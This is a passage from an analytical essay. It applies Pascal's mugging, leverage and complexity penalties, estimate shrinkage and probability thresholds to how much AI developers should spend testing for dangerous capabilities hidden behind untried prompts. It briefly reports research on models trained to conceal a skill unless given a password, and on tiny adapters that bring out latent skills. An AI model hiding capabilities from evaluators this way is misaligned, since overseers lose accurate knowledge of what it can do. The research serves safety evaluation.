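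That probability amounts to only 226 bits, the same as for any particular sequence of 226 coin tosses. According to *Pascal's Muggle*, the eyes supply the brain with about a megabit a second even after some processing. Looking round a room on Earth produces experiences that, at face value, belong to only 10^11 of the 10^80 centuries of life, which is a likelihood ratio of about 10^69. Believing that one is also among the 10,000 people who do most to save those galaxies takes only another 23 bits, because most of the improbability lies in being an early Earthling at all.

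If later civilisations run simulations of their ancestors, and 10^20 simulated people see the same room for every real one, then looking round the room proves much less, because what you see can't be taken at face value. Yudkowsky replies that the penalty doesn't by itself give anyone a reason to believe in such simulations. He also warns against taking a tiny prior literally while explaining away all the evidence that could outweigh it. Someone who does both will never change their mind, even if the prior is as high as one in a million.

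### Revising the prior after a miracle

A less stubborn Muggle could accept the penalty and still pay. Suppose the mugger offers to save 3^^^3 people and the sky then splits open, which the Muggle would have given less than a one-in-a-billion chance that morning. Seeing this raises the probability of the mugger's story from 1 / 3^^^3 to at least 10^9 / 3^^^3. The expected benefit is then at least a billion lives, which is well worth five dollars. Yudkowsky finds this reasoning "a bit suspicious", because the Muggle pays while still almost certain that the money will do no good.

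Yudkowsky would rather give up the prior. Suppose someone assigns a hypothesis a probability of 10^-100 and then sees evidence for it with a likelihood ratio of 10^10. Bayes' theorem raises the probability to 10^-90. But someone with well-calibrated priors should expect to wait ten billion days for this to happen. If it happens sooner, most likely the prior was wrong or the evidence is weaker than it seems. Yudkowsky would pay the five dollars if the sky opened, and would listen carefully to what the mugger said about estimating probabilities.

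The mugger in the essay objects that anyone who would take him seriously after a miracle must already think he has some chance of being honest, because the miracle has some chance of happening. Yudkowsky concedes that refusing him is incoherent, but defends it as a result of limited computing power. For example, a person who doesn't know everything that follows from a set of axioms might give a theorem a 50% chance of being true, then more than 90% after hearing of a lemma that implies it. In the mugger's case, however, Yudkowsky won't revise his prior until he sees a real miracle rather than an imagined one.

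Critics have objected that the comparison fails at exactly this point. The lemma changes people's minds as soon as they think of it. If someone has already worked out how they would react to a hole in the sky, limited computing power isn't stopping them from taking that into account now. Suppose they give the hole a probability of 10^-12, and would afterwards give the mugger's story 1 chance in 1,000. Then the story's probability today is at least

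10^-12 × 10^-3 = 10^-15,

which is nowhere near as small as 1 / 3^^^3. Multiplied by 3^^^3 lives, it makes the mugger's offer irresistible again, without any miracle. This objection seems right, and *Pascal's Muggle* has no good answer to it.

A developer can use the same inequality. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that somebody will appear to demonstrate a dangerous capability within a year of the model's release, and would be 90% confident that the demonstration was genuine. The developer must then already give the capability a probability of at least 0.9%, whatever is at stake. A developer doesn't really believe the probability is one in a billion if they would drop that figure as soon as a convincing video appeared.

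Yudkowsky calls the proposal "recent and weak even by my standards" and expects that someone may soon find holes in it. He also considers what the world would have to be like for the two penalties to match real frequencies. His best answer is an exotic multiverse in which each universe has a fixed amount of reality to divide among everything in it, so anyone in a universe of 3^^^3 parts is only 1 / 3^^^3 as real. He admits he is confused about what this means.

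### A side bet, and many copies

Critics also doubt that anyone believes the probabilities that the penalty requires. In their example, the mugger adds, with the sky still open, that if he is telling the truth about the 3^^^3 lives, a 1,000-to-1 outsider will win tomorrow's horse race. Many people would be tempted to put a little money on the horse. Giving the mugger's story even a 1 in 1,000 chance roughly doubles the horse's chance, to 2 in 1,000. Someone who gave the story a chance of 10^9 / 3^^^3 would see no reason to bet. So people who refuse to pay the mugger probably have some other reason, and the critics think it is that there is an upper limit to how much people value any outcome. This may describe how people think, but people can be wrong about probabilities, so it doesn't show that the penalty is mistaken.

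Another objection is that even an ideal reasoner shouldn't use the penalty. Suppose there are 3^^^3 copies of you. A being with vast powers, disguised as an ordinary man, asks one copy for five dollars and will kill all the others if that copy refuses. According to Hanson's argument, you are extremely unlikely to be the copy he asks. But all the copies think alike, so you can choose one policy for all of them before finding out which one you are, as updateless decision theory recommends. If the story is true, a policy of paying is certain to save almost 3^^^3 lives, whichever copy you are, so there is no reason to lower the story's probability to 1 / 3^^^3.

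Defenders of the penalty can answer with a world that has just as many copies but no powerful being, and where one copy in ten billion meets an ordinary liar. This world is far more probable than the other, and in it a policy of paying wastes five dollars an enormous number of times, so refusing looks better. The critics can then propose a world with (3^^^3)² copies, 3^^^3 of whom meet a being who really controls 3^^^3 others. Now paying looks better, until someone suggests a world of the same size that contains only liars. The answer keeps switching, like the running total of 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …, and depends on which world one considers last. The objection therefore undermines the case for paying the mugger as well as the case for refusing.

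The disagreement is partly about what it means to be a random person. Suppose a fair coin creates one person if it lands heads and two if it lands tails, and each person created may bet on how it landed. Someone who cares equally about everybody's winnings should bet as if tails had a probability of 2/3, because two people win that bet if the coin landed tails. Similarly, someone who adds up value across all copies has to give more weight to worlds with more copies. If there is no limit to how large a population might be, the total weight can be infinite, and in that case the chance that the mugger is honest is undefined. The penalty gives a definite answer if people count themselves as random members of whatever population exists, but someone who adds up value across copies wouldn't bet that way.

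Early readers of Yudkowsky's original post also noticed that the mugger could threaten to fill a farm with 3^^^^^3 suffering pigs instead of threatening people. *Pascal's Muggle* suggests counting points in a network of causes and effects rather than counting people, since only a few points can control a vast number of others. This approach applies to the pigs, but it may not apply to a single thing of immense value that has few parts.

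### Not rewarding large numbers

Another reply to Yudkowsky keeps the ordinary probabilities and defends refusing as a policy, because anyone who pays will soon meet more muggers. Robbers use guns because people hand over money at gunpoint, and they would use anything else that worked equally well. But once the mugger has torn open the sky, he has gone to far more trouble than five dollars is worth, so he has little reason to lie and it is safe to pay him.

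This explains most people's reactions fairly well. But discouraging liars has only ordinary benefits. If the mugger's story has even a 1 in 10^15 chance of being true, the lives at stake outweigh the harm done by every false mugger on Earth. So the policy still needs something like the leverage penalty, or a cap, to work.

It still has a practical use in testing, because people who write about catastrophes respond to incentives. If a developer's testing budget rose in proportion to the number of deaths in a scenario, writers would soon put more deaths in their scenarios, since adding three zeros takes no effort. A sensible developer would therefore ignore differences between large numbers that nobody can check. The figure of 8 billion deaths can be checked, because it comes from a count of people alive. The figure of 10^23 future lives in the earlier table depends on many more assumptions.

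### What the penalty costs a tester

Testers can work out how much evidence they would need to believe that everyone's life depends on them. If k is 1, the prior is 1 in 8 billion, and raising it to even odds takes about 33 bits of evidence.

| Lives at stake | Evidence needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|
| Everyone now alive (8 billion) | 33 bits |
| 10^23 future people | 76 bits |
| 10^80 centuries of life, with all humans sharing responsibility | 226 bits |
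| A googolplex | 3.3 × 10^100 bits |

Testers have that much evidence from going to work. They remember the job interview, their pass opens the door, and they can log in to an unreleased model. Someone picked at random from the world's population would be very unlikely to have all these experiences without the job. A tester who still worries about being deluded can ask a colleague or look at a payslip. If a thousand people share the responsibility, k is 1,000 and the requirement drops to 23 bits.

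Once testers have this evidence, the penalty no longer affects their calculations, so the break-even probability for a disaster that kills everyone is still 1 in 80 billion. Yudkowsky would presumably agree, since *Pascal's Muggle* holds that stakes on the scale of the visible universe pose no special problem for ordinary reasoning. It also criticizes the use of "Pascal's mugging" for any high-stakes proposition, whether or not its probability is low.

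The penalty also depends on the tester's position, but the developer wants to know about the model. Suppose an accountant who has no say over the release reads the complete test results and concludes that there is 1 chance in 100 that some untried prompt would unlock the capability. A tester who agreed with the accountant about the results, but then divided by 8 billion for leverage, would put the chance at 1 in 800 billion. One of them must be wrong, because whether the prompt works doesn't depend on who is asking.

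Perhaps the penalty applies to the person who would misuse the model, and any particular user is very unlikely to be the one who finds the prompt and kills everybody. But the developer needs to know the chance that at least one user will, and there may be billions of users. Hanson's argument limits the share of people who can have that much power, not the chance that one such person exists. For instance, only a few people in history could have started a nuclear war, but their small number doesn't show that nuclear war is unlikely.

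The penalty helps more with the row of the table where losses had no upper limit. Without it, a developer has to worry most about the most extravagant catastrophes, such as a model that somehow harms 10^100 beings in other universes. If there is no evidence for such a story, the penalty reduces its expected loss to about one life. At the earlier value of $10 million per life, that is still ten times the price of another round of testing, so the developer needs another reason to think the story unlikely. That reason has to lower the probability by a factor of more than ten, and four bits of complexity would lower it by a factor of 16.

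### Shrinking the estimate instead

The other proposal lowers the estimated value of an action when the estimate is unreliable. The charity evaluator GiveWell proposed this in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), which criticises donors who multiply a few rough guesses together and give to the charity with the highest result. Some of these donors argued that charities working to prevent human extinction must be best, since any imaginable chance of success would be enough.

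Restaurant reviews show why estimates shouldn't be taken literally. Most people would rather eat at a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars than at one with three reviews averaging 5. GiveWell found a beer-rating site that deals with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each equal to the site's average of 3.66. With the same adjustment, the restaurant with three reviews would fall to 3.97 and the other only to 4.70.

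For estimates of how much good an action does, GiveWell assumes that both the prior and the error in the estimate follow normal distributions, or bell curves. Let the prior have a mean of 0 and a variance of s², and let the estimate be X with an error variance of e². (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values typically spread.) The adjusted value is an average of 0 and X in which each is weighted by one over its variance. This simplifies to

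X × s² / (s² + e²).

If the estimate is precise, e is small and the adjusted value is close to X. If the estimate is poor, the adjusted value is close to zero.

GiveWell then supposes that the mugger's claim is so rough that the true value could easily be 0 or 2X, which makes the error as large as X itself. The formula becomes

X × s² / (s² + X²),

and beyond X = s the adjusted value gets smaller as X grows.

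| Claimed value (X), with s = 1 | Adjusted value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.099 |
| 100 | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 0.000001 |

This approach lowers the probability more steeply than the leverage penalty, which gives larger and smaller claims equal weight. A threat to harm 100 people now carries less weight than a threat to harm one, and a threat to harm 3^^^3 people carries almost none. GiveWell thinks this fits common sense, and it explains why Bostrom's mugger would have done better with a modest offer.

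The result depends mostly on the assumption about error, though, and that assumption is open to question. If e stays fixed as X grows, the adjusted value rises in proportion to X, and the mugger wins. If e² grows in proportion to X, the adjusted value levels off. It falls only when e² grows faster than X. Critics have also pointed out that the prior already includes a suspicion of large claims, so making the error grow as well may count that suspicion twice. A bell curve also fits the mugger's offer poorly. Either he is lying and the value is 0, or he is honest and the value is X, and there's hardly any chance that he will save half or twice as many people as he promised. With only two possibilities, the expected value is p × X, which again depends on how small p is.

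The formula can give bizarre results for AI testing. Suppose that rounds of testing are worth nothing on average after costs, give or take $1 million, so that s is $1 million. An analyst estimates that the next round has a 1 in a million chance of preventing human extinction. If preventing extinction is worth $80 quadrillion, the round's estimated value is $80 billion. With an error of $80 billion, its adjusted value is $12.50. A round with an estimated value of $2 million and an error of $2 million would have an adjusted value of $400,000.

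Shrinking a wild guess to $12.50 may be reasonable, but the formula would still reduce $80 billion to about $125,000 if the analyst had excellent data and the error was only 1% of the estimate. The developer then wouldn't pay $1 million for the round. This is the Muggle's mistake again. On a bell curve, $80 billion is 80,000 standard deviations from the mean, which is so improbable that even very good evidence can't make it credible.

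### Heavier tails

The bell curve is a questionable choice of prior because its tails are so thin. It gives a probability of less than 1 in 10^23 to a result ten or more standard deviations above the mean. Few actions do as much good as eradicating smallpox did, but a sensible prior shouldn't make such actions nearly impossible.

GiveWell also allows for a log-normal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, and says that the same analysis applies to the logarithms. Let the prior's middle value be 1, let s be the standard deviation of the prior's logarithm, and let t be that of the estimate's. The middle of the adjusted distribution is then

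X^(s² / (s² + t²)).

If s and t are equal, this is the square root of X. A claim to do a million times as much good as usual shrinks to a thousand times, and a claim of a trillion times shrinks to a million. The adjustment is still severe, but bigger claims no longer count for less than smaller ones. An estimate with an error of 1% would hardly shrink, so the developer with excellent data would now pay for the round. The mugger's claim counts for little only if t grows quickly with the size of the claim. That growth seems reasonable when he has no evidence, but not when somebody has measured the effect.

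Some quantities have even heavier tails and follow a power law, in which the chance of a loss of at least x falls as 1 / x^a. If a is greater than 1, each tenfold range of losses adds less to the expected loss than the one before, and the total is finite. If a is 1, every range adds the same amount, as with the leverage penalty. If a is less than 1, the largest losses dominate the expected loss, so a mugger can again strengthen the threat by naming a larger loss.

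A developer therefore has to know how heavy the tail is, and GiveWell admits that priors are hard to justify. The beer site has no formal reason for adding ten imaginary reviews instead of 1 or 100, and its rankings changed dramatically when it apparently reduced the number. The site at least knows the average rating of all its beers, but a developer could compare the next round of testing with earlier rounds on the same model, tests of older and weaker models, or safety tests of other technologies, and each comparison might give a different prior.

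Even slight doubt that the tail is thin can bring the mugging back. Suppose a developer is 99.99% sure that the tail is thin, but gives a 1 in 10,000 chance to a power law with a = ½. A loss at least a million times the usual size then has a probability of about 1 in 10 million and adds at least 0.1 of a usual loss to the expected total. One at least a trillion times the usual size has a probability of about 1 in 10 billion and adds at least 100 usual losses. The contributions keep growing as long as larger losses are possible. To avoid this without a cap, the developer would have to be practically certain that the tail is thin, and past tests include too few extreme cases to justify that certainty.

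## Lowering the probability of complicated hypotheses

The complexity penalty, the other half of Yudkowsky's proposal, gives almost no reason to doubt that a dangerous untried prompt exists, even though a long prompt takes a lot of describing. It is more useful for working out whether a skill was already in the model or came from the person who wrote the prompt.

### Half for every bit

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "01" have a low K, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the full list of results can print them. A hypothesis also has a K, the length of the shortest program that computes its predictions, and the complexity penalty gives it a prior probability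 of 2^-K.

Suppose it takes 20 bits to pick out a hypothesis, which is like answering 20 yes-or-no questions. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible sets of answers, so the hypothesis starts with a probability of about one in a million.

The penalty has a justification independent of Pascal's mugging. If hypotheses exclude one another, their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, and the number of possible descriptions doubles with every extra bit. Most long descriptions must therefore have tiny probabilities, whatever prior one chooses. This doesn't show that the probability has to halve with each bit, or that any particular complicated hypothesis is unlikely. K also depends on the programming language. Switching languages can change K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates one into the other, but 100 bits could change a probability by a factor of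 about 10^30.

### From a googol to a googolplex

If the mugger offers to save a googol lives (10^100), the penalty may well be enough. A googol is about 2^332, so if the mugger's story takes more than 332 bits to specify, the expected number of lives saved is less than one. *Pascal’s Muggle* argues that the story would take more, because a full description has to include the physics of the mugger's home universe and the state of mind that led to the offer. Similarly, "Thor did it" is a short explanation of lightning in English, but a program that simulated Thor's mind would be much longer than one that simulated the laws of electromagnetism. Bostrom's mugger, who offered 10^18 days of happy life, is even easier to refuse, since 60 bits are enough to bring the expected gain below one day.

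To offset a googolplex, 10^(10^100), however, the story would have to take about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. But a googolplex takes only a few symbols to write, and so does 3^^^3. If the rest of the mugger's story takes 10,000 bits, its prior is about 1 in 10^3010. Multiplying a googolplex by that prior lowers the exponent from 10^100 to 10^100 − 3,010, which makes no practical difference.

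The problem also arises when nobody makes an offer. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), the mathematician Peter de Blanc considers an agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis consistent with its observations. A computable rule, such as a penalty based on program length, sets a minimum for each probability. He proves that if the agent's utility function is computable, the expected utility of any untried action is undefined unless the function is bounded.

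The proof lists all programs in order and defines B(n) as the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. B grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, whereas the minimum probabilities shrink at a rate that a computer can calculate. So infinitely many hypotheses have a utility larger in magnitude than one divided by their probability. Each of them adds or subtracts at least 1 in the expected utility sum, so the sum does not converge.

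Evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many of these hypotheses fit any finite set of observations. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) gives a second proof, which covers an agent that keeps acting and observing. A hypothesis that has correctly predicted everything so far is at least as probable as it was at the start, so the sum still doesn't converge. A developer who used such a prior and put no limit on losses would therefore still have this problem after a million tests that found no dangerous capabilities.

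De Blanc thinks bounded utility may be the simplest solution. The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses, or have a utility function that no computer can calculate. For instance, an agent whose utility was the Kolmogorov complexity of its own experiences would have unbounded utility but finite expected utility, though it's hard to think of anyone who would want such a utility function.

Yudkowsky's way out is to use both penalties, because huge numbers defeat the complexity penalty and the leverage penalty alone leaves an infinite total. With both, a hypothesis about N lives contributes

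2^-K × (k / N) × N = k × 2^-K

lives. In a suitably designed programming language, the values of 2^-K for all programs add up to at most 1, so the whole sum is at most k. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, because the probability now depends on the size of the outcome as well as the length of the program, and for huge outcomes it falls below any minimum that a computer could calculate. Penalising computing time, Yudkowsky's earlier idea, would also work, but *Pascal's Mugging* points out that it would favour the theory that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which takes far less computing than real galaxies do.

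### Ten to the five hundredth prompts

A developer worried about human extinction doesn't need to consider a number as large as a googolplex. The break-even probability in that case was 1 in 80 billion, and 37 bits of complexity would bring p below it. An untried prompt seems to have far more than 37 bits.

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, possible prompts of 100 tokens. Testers who tried a billion of them every second for a billion years would cover fewer than 1 in 10^474. But the number of possible prompts is little help in estimating the risk, because it depends only on vocabulary size and prompt length, and would be the same whether or not the model could design a virus.

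Under the complexity penalty, this enormous number seems to help the developer. Specifying one prompt out of 10^500 takes about 1,661 bits, so "this particular prompt works" would get a prior of about 1 in 10^500. Ordinary English takes fewer bits because each word is partly predictable from the ones before, but even three random tokens take 50 bits.

However, the fear is that some prompt works, rather than one particular prompt. That is a short statement, so a penalty for complexity hardly lowers its probability. "Prompt A works or prompt B works" takes longer to write than "prompt A works", but it can't be less probable. Similarly, a detailed story about how a model causes a disaster is improbable because every detail has to be right, but the claim that it causes a disaster somehow doesn't depend on any particular details.

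The chances of success for the 10^500 prompts can add up to more than 1, because several prompts may work at once. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a dangerous skill, and that if it does, a million different wordings will bring it out. Each of those wordings has a 1% chance of working, so their probabilities add up to 10,000. We therefore can't assume that the probabilities of all the prompts add up to at most 1 and conclude that the average prompt has at most a 1 in 10^500 chance of working.

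Hypotheses of the form "the shortest working prompt is x" do exclude one another, provided there is a rule for ties, such as taking the first in alphabetical order. Their probabilities must therefore add up to at most 1, and the total is exactly the number the developer wants:

P(some prompt works) = the sum, over every prompt x, of P(the shortest working prompt is x).

If the total is 1%, then on average each prompt of 100 tokens has at most a 1 in 10^502 chance of being the shortest one that works. But the developer has to add all of these chances together, which gives the same 1%, so they can't infer the size of the total risk from how thinly it is spread across prompts.

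Using the penalty to set each term doesn't change this much. If each 100-token prompt gets a probability of about 1 in 10^500 for its content, and there are 10^500 such prompts, the penalty and the count cancel. The remaining penalty is for stating the length, "100 tokens", which takes perhaps a dozen bits, and doubling the length typically adds only one or two more. The chance that the shortest working prompt has exactly n tokens must eventually shrink as n grows, or the total would exceed 1, but it might not start shrinking until n is in the thousands. Testers can't even rule out the very short prompts by trying them all, since the 10^15 prompts of three tokens would take about 32 years to test at a million a second.

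### When the prompt contains the answer

Prompt length does matter in another way, because a long enough prompt can supply the skill itself. In the extreme case, a user pastes in complete instructions for making a weapon and asks the model to repeat them. The model then produces dangerous text, but it contains nothing the user didn't already have.

*Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) proves a much more general version of this. It shows that a single transformer (the kind of neural network behind most language models) can compute any computable function if given the right prompt, so for that network, some prompt works for each task a computer can do. But the prompt is in effect a program, and somebody has to know how to write it. The developer should therefore ask whether a prompt containing much less information than the skill would work.

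In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) make this precise by adapting Kolmogorov complexity. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that achieves that score. The information that a model contains about the task is the amount by which access to the model shortens this program. They suggest that if a model contains little information about an unsafe task, releasing its weights doesn't make that task any easier.

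Suppose an attack program is 40,000 bits long, and no shorter program could produce a working attack. If a 500-bit prompt gets the model to write it, nearly all the information came from the model, and the capability was latent. If the prompt has to contain 39,000 bits of the attack, most of the information came from the user.

Memorisation researchers use a simpler test of this kind. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) counts a text as memorised if some prompt with fewer tokens than the text gets the model to produce it. The test can mislead because prompts produced by automated search often contain words from the target text, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) found. Counting tokens instead of bits makes the problem worse, since a gibberish token can carry up to 17 bits and a predictable English word may carry only two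 or three.

A prompt that contains few bits can still be hard to find. *The Elicitation Game* describes models trained to hide a skill unless the prompt contained a password. A password of eight random letters holds about 38 bits and no information about the skill, so the skill is entirely latent, but a user is very unlikely to guess the password. In multiple-choice tests, however, other prompts also brought out the hidden skills. A prompt that contains many bits doesn't show that the user is an expert, because anyone can paste in a textbook. A better measure would count only the information that the user couldn't easily look up.

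### How little it takes

Several recent experiments measure how much information it takes to bring out an ordinary skill. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models on school mathematics, English-to-French translation, and following instructions. Some of the short programs they wrote gave the model a prompt with worked examples, some trained it on a few examples, and some added a small set of trained numbers called an adapter. They counted the bits in each program, including any compressed data but not the standard software libraries.

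Without help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text, raised the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. Such a short program could hardly contain the skill, and another experiment supports this. The best program of any length got the smaller Olmo3-7B to 67.6% after the model's initial training, but only to 1.1% when its weights were random.

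Some skills take much longer programs to bring out. SmolLM3, the smallest of the three models, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. After the developer trained the model further, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. That training included practice problems for the same test, which may explain part of the change. A dangerous skill could therefore take gigabytes to bring out of one version of a model and about a kilobyte to bring out of the next.

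In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used an even smaller addition, an adapter of 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, these total 208 bits, about as much information as 13 random tokens. The researchers trained the adapter by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and learns only whether each answer was right. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on the same school mathematics test from 76% to 91%, but elsewhere they report an untrained score of 88.2% for this model, which would make the gain much smaller. More convincingly, 13 numbers raised the average on a wider set of six mathematics tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the gain from retraining the whole model.

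*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that models can store 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model of this size could store about 27 billion bits, far more than these 208. Morris and Mireshghallah's team suggest that the model already had the knowledge and the adapter changed only the style, perhaps by making the answers longer. They tested only mathematics, and Llama models needed about ten times as many numbers as Qwen models did.

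The adapter also shows why the complexity penalty should not be applied to one particular string. There are about 4 × 10^62 possible settings of 208 bits, so a naive prior would make it extremely unlikely that this one worked, yet ordinary training found it. But the training used 7,500 problems with known answers and made four attempts per problem in each of three passes, which could provide up to 90,000 bits of feedback. Someone trying to bring out a weapons skill this way would need some means of grading the answers, which may be harder to get than the 208 bits.

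*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* takes a similar approach but trains randomly chosen parameters instead of a designed adapter. Training 10 to 100 of them closed up to half the gap between the original model and a fully retrained one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that one adapter stored about 2 bits per parameter and might store more with longer training. At that rate, 100 parameters would hold about 200 bits.

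### Eliciting and teaching

In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a measure meant to distinguish skills that training taught a model from skills that were already latent. Before the model trains on each example, they record how many bits it would need to encode the correct answer, which measures how surprising the answer is. They add these up, then subtract the number of bits the finished model would need for the same number of new examples. If the model needs 150 bits for 100 examples during training, and the finished model needs half a bit for each new one, the excess is 150 − 50 = 100 bits. A low excess suggests that the skill was latent, and a high one suggests that the training taught it. Random answers give an excess of about zero, because a model can memorise them but learns nothing that helps with new examples.

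If a model is unsure which of 1,024 equally likely rules to follow, and each rule gives a different answer to an example, seeing the right answer to that one example removes 10 bits of uncertainty. *Bits That Count* applies this measure to real models and reports that a few bits in a single example are often enough to unlock much of a model's best performance on a skill it already has, while teaching a new skill to the same standard takes orders of magnitude more bits. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) similarly found that models learned individual facts faster when they already had some latent knowledge of them.

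However, the measure can make learning an answer format look like learning a new skill. A model may fail a test only because it writes its answers in the wrong form, and the first few examples then teach it the right one. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer itself. The measure also averages over all the inputs in a test, so a dangerous skill that appears on rare inputs might barely change the measure. For example, a rule that saves one bit on 1 input in 1,000 improves the average by 0.001 bits.

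A developer could use these methods to look for dangerous skills. If a few hundred bits of training brought one out, the developer would know that it was latent, and that a user might find a prompt that did the same. A failed search would be harder to interpret, because no general method can calculate the length of the shortest program for a task. Every figure from these experiments is therefore an upper limit. A developer who doesn't find a short program can't rule out that one exists, just as a tester whose prompts have all failed can't rule out that another prompt would work.

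## Ignoring tiny probabilities and unsupported possibilities

A developer who can't show that p is below c / L might still leave p out of the calculation. Philosophers have defended two policies of this kind. One is to treat every probability below some threshold as zero, however large the loss. The other is to disregard a possibility because it is outlandish, or because nobody has useful evidence about how likely it is. The mugger's magic powers are extremely improbable and outlandish, so either policy lets Pascal keep his wallet. An untried prompt may be very unlikely to work, but the idea that it might work isn't outlandish.

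### Where to put the threshold

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli devised the St Petersburg gamble and proposed the first threshold for ignoring small probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* points out that the gamble pays no more than $4 three times out of four, so it seems absurd to pay millions to play. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, quotes Bernoulli's advice that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls". According to *Ignoring Small Chances*, he regarded more than five coin tosses as "morally impossible". That happens about 3% of the time, so his threshold wasn't especially tiny.

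To ignore an outcome in this sense, you set its probability to zero for the decision at hand, scale up the other probabilities so that they add up to 1, and maximise expected value as usual. You can do this while still believing that the outcome could happen.

The philosopher N. J. J. Smith argues that rational people may ignore tiny probabilities but don't have to. *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down*, by Rethink Priorities, a research group that advises donors, explains his argument with a building plan. If the plan calls for a board 10.5 cm wide, the builder can use one that is 2 mm off, because the building will be just as good. Smith thinks all rules for practical activities need a margin like this, including those of decision theory. But the builder can explain why 2 mm makes no difference, perhaps because the fixings still fit. An AI developer would need a similar explanation of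 why a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe makes no difference, and Smith's principle doesn't provide one.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people should ignore very small probabilities, whatever is at stake. Otherwise they can keep paying for long shots and very probably end up poor and close to death. Because people only live once, they have a good reason to avoid choices that will probably make their lives go badly, even if those choices look good on average. This reason applies to a developer about to give up every benefit of a model to avoid a tiny risk, but hardly to a large company paying for one more $1 million round of testing, which it can easily afford.

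Monton derives his threshold from the $50 he would pay to play the St Petersburg gamble. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the gamble's expected value, so he counts the first 50 tosses and ignores the rest, which gives a threshold of about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Condorcet had earlier chosen much higher thresholds, based on risks of death that don't worry reasonable people. The last column of the table shows how large an expected loss each would ignore if an untried prompt could kill everyone alive, a loss valued at $8 × 10^16 as before.

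| Who | Threshold | Basis | Expected loss at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,000 | The chance that a 56-year-old man dies within a day | $8 trillion |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | The difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within a day | About $550 billion |
| Monton | About 1 in 2 quadrillion | A price of $50 for the St Petersburg gamble | About $40 |

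Under Buffon's threshold, the developer could refuse to pay $1 million to avert an expected loss of nearly $8 trillion, which is hard to defend. Monton's threshold would make no difference here, because the developer would already have stopped at the break-even probability of 1 in 80 billion. It matters only when the stakes are larger. With 10^23 future lives at stake, the break-even probability was 1 in 10^24, and under Monton's threshold the developer could stop at a probability 500 million times higher.

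The obvious objection is that the threshold is arbitrary, since Buffon's and Monton's differ by a factor of 200 billion. Monton accepts that the threshold can vary between people, within reason, but thinks each person should use the same one for every decision. Kosonen replies that this may be fine for people's own preferences but is less reasonable in ethics. That objection applies to AI developers, because they choose a threshold on behalf of everyone the model might harm.

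No threshold excludes only the bad gambles, either. If the threshold is just below 1 in 2 quadrillion, a 1 in 2 quadrillion chance of a large enough prize still beats any sure thing, which seems no less fanatical than accepting a slightly smaller chance. Someone with a threshold must also be timid, in Beckstead and Thomas's sense, when the chance of winning with the devil's tickets falls below it.

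### What a zero leaves out

Setting a probability to zero discards information a person may need for other choices. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, imagines a clinician who ignores risks below 1 in 500,000. An ordinary dose of vaccine has a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the patient. If the clinician adds a chemical that turns the dose pink, the chance rises to 1 in 1 million. The clinician counts both risks as zero and so has no reason to choose the safer dose.

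Moving the threshold between the two risks would fix this, but the threshold would then depend on which doses are available. If a third, even safer dose becomes available, the threshold has to move again, and the clinician who preferred the ordinary dose to no vaccine now has the opposite preference. It is odd that a new option would change how the old ones compare.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold also means ignoring how large the loss would be. Barrington describes a car that will set off the world's nuclear weapons if it hits a pedestrian. If the chance of hitting someone is below the threshold, a driver who follows this rule should be as willing to take this car to work as an ordinary one.

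Another of Barrington's examples is especially troubling for testers. Your housemate sleeps at home on one random night a year, and you ignore probabilities below 1 in 350. A billionaire offers you $1 billion if the housemate is home tonight, and asks for one cent if not. You refuse because you treat the chance as zero. Testing for a dangerous capability is a similar bet, since it uses resources now and is useful only if the capability is there. A developer who has rounded the probability of that capability down to zero should refuse even a one-cent test for a capability that could kill everyone, and is then unlikely to discover that the rounding was a mistake.

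### A billion prompts

How small a probability is also depends on how finely you divide up the possibilities. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a drive to the shops with a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident. If the drive is five miles long, the chance of an accident in any particular inch is about 1 in 32 billion. Someone who considered each inch separately might ignore the risk in every one and not wear a seatbelt. Drivers avoid this mistake by considering the whole journey, or many journeys. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* treats wearing a seatbelt as a way to reduce an overall risk.

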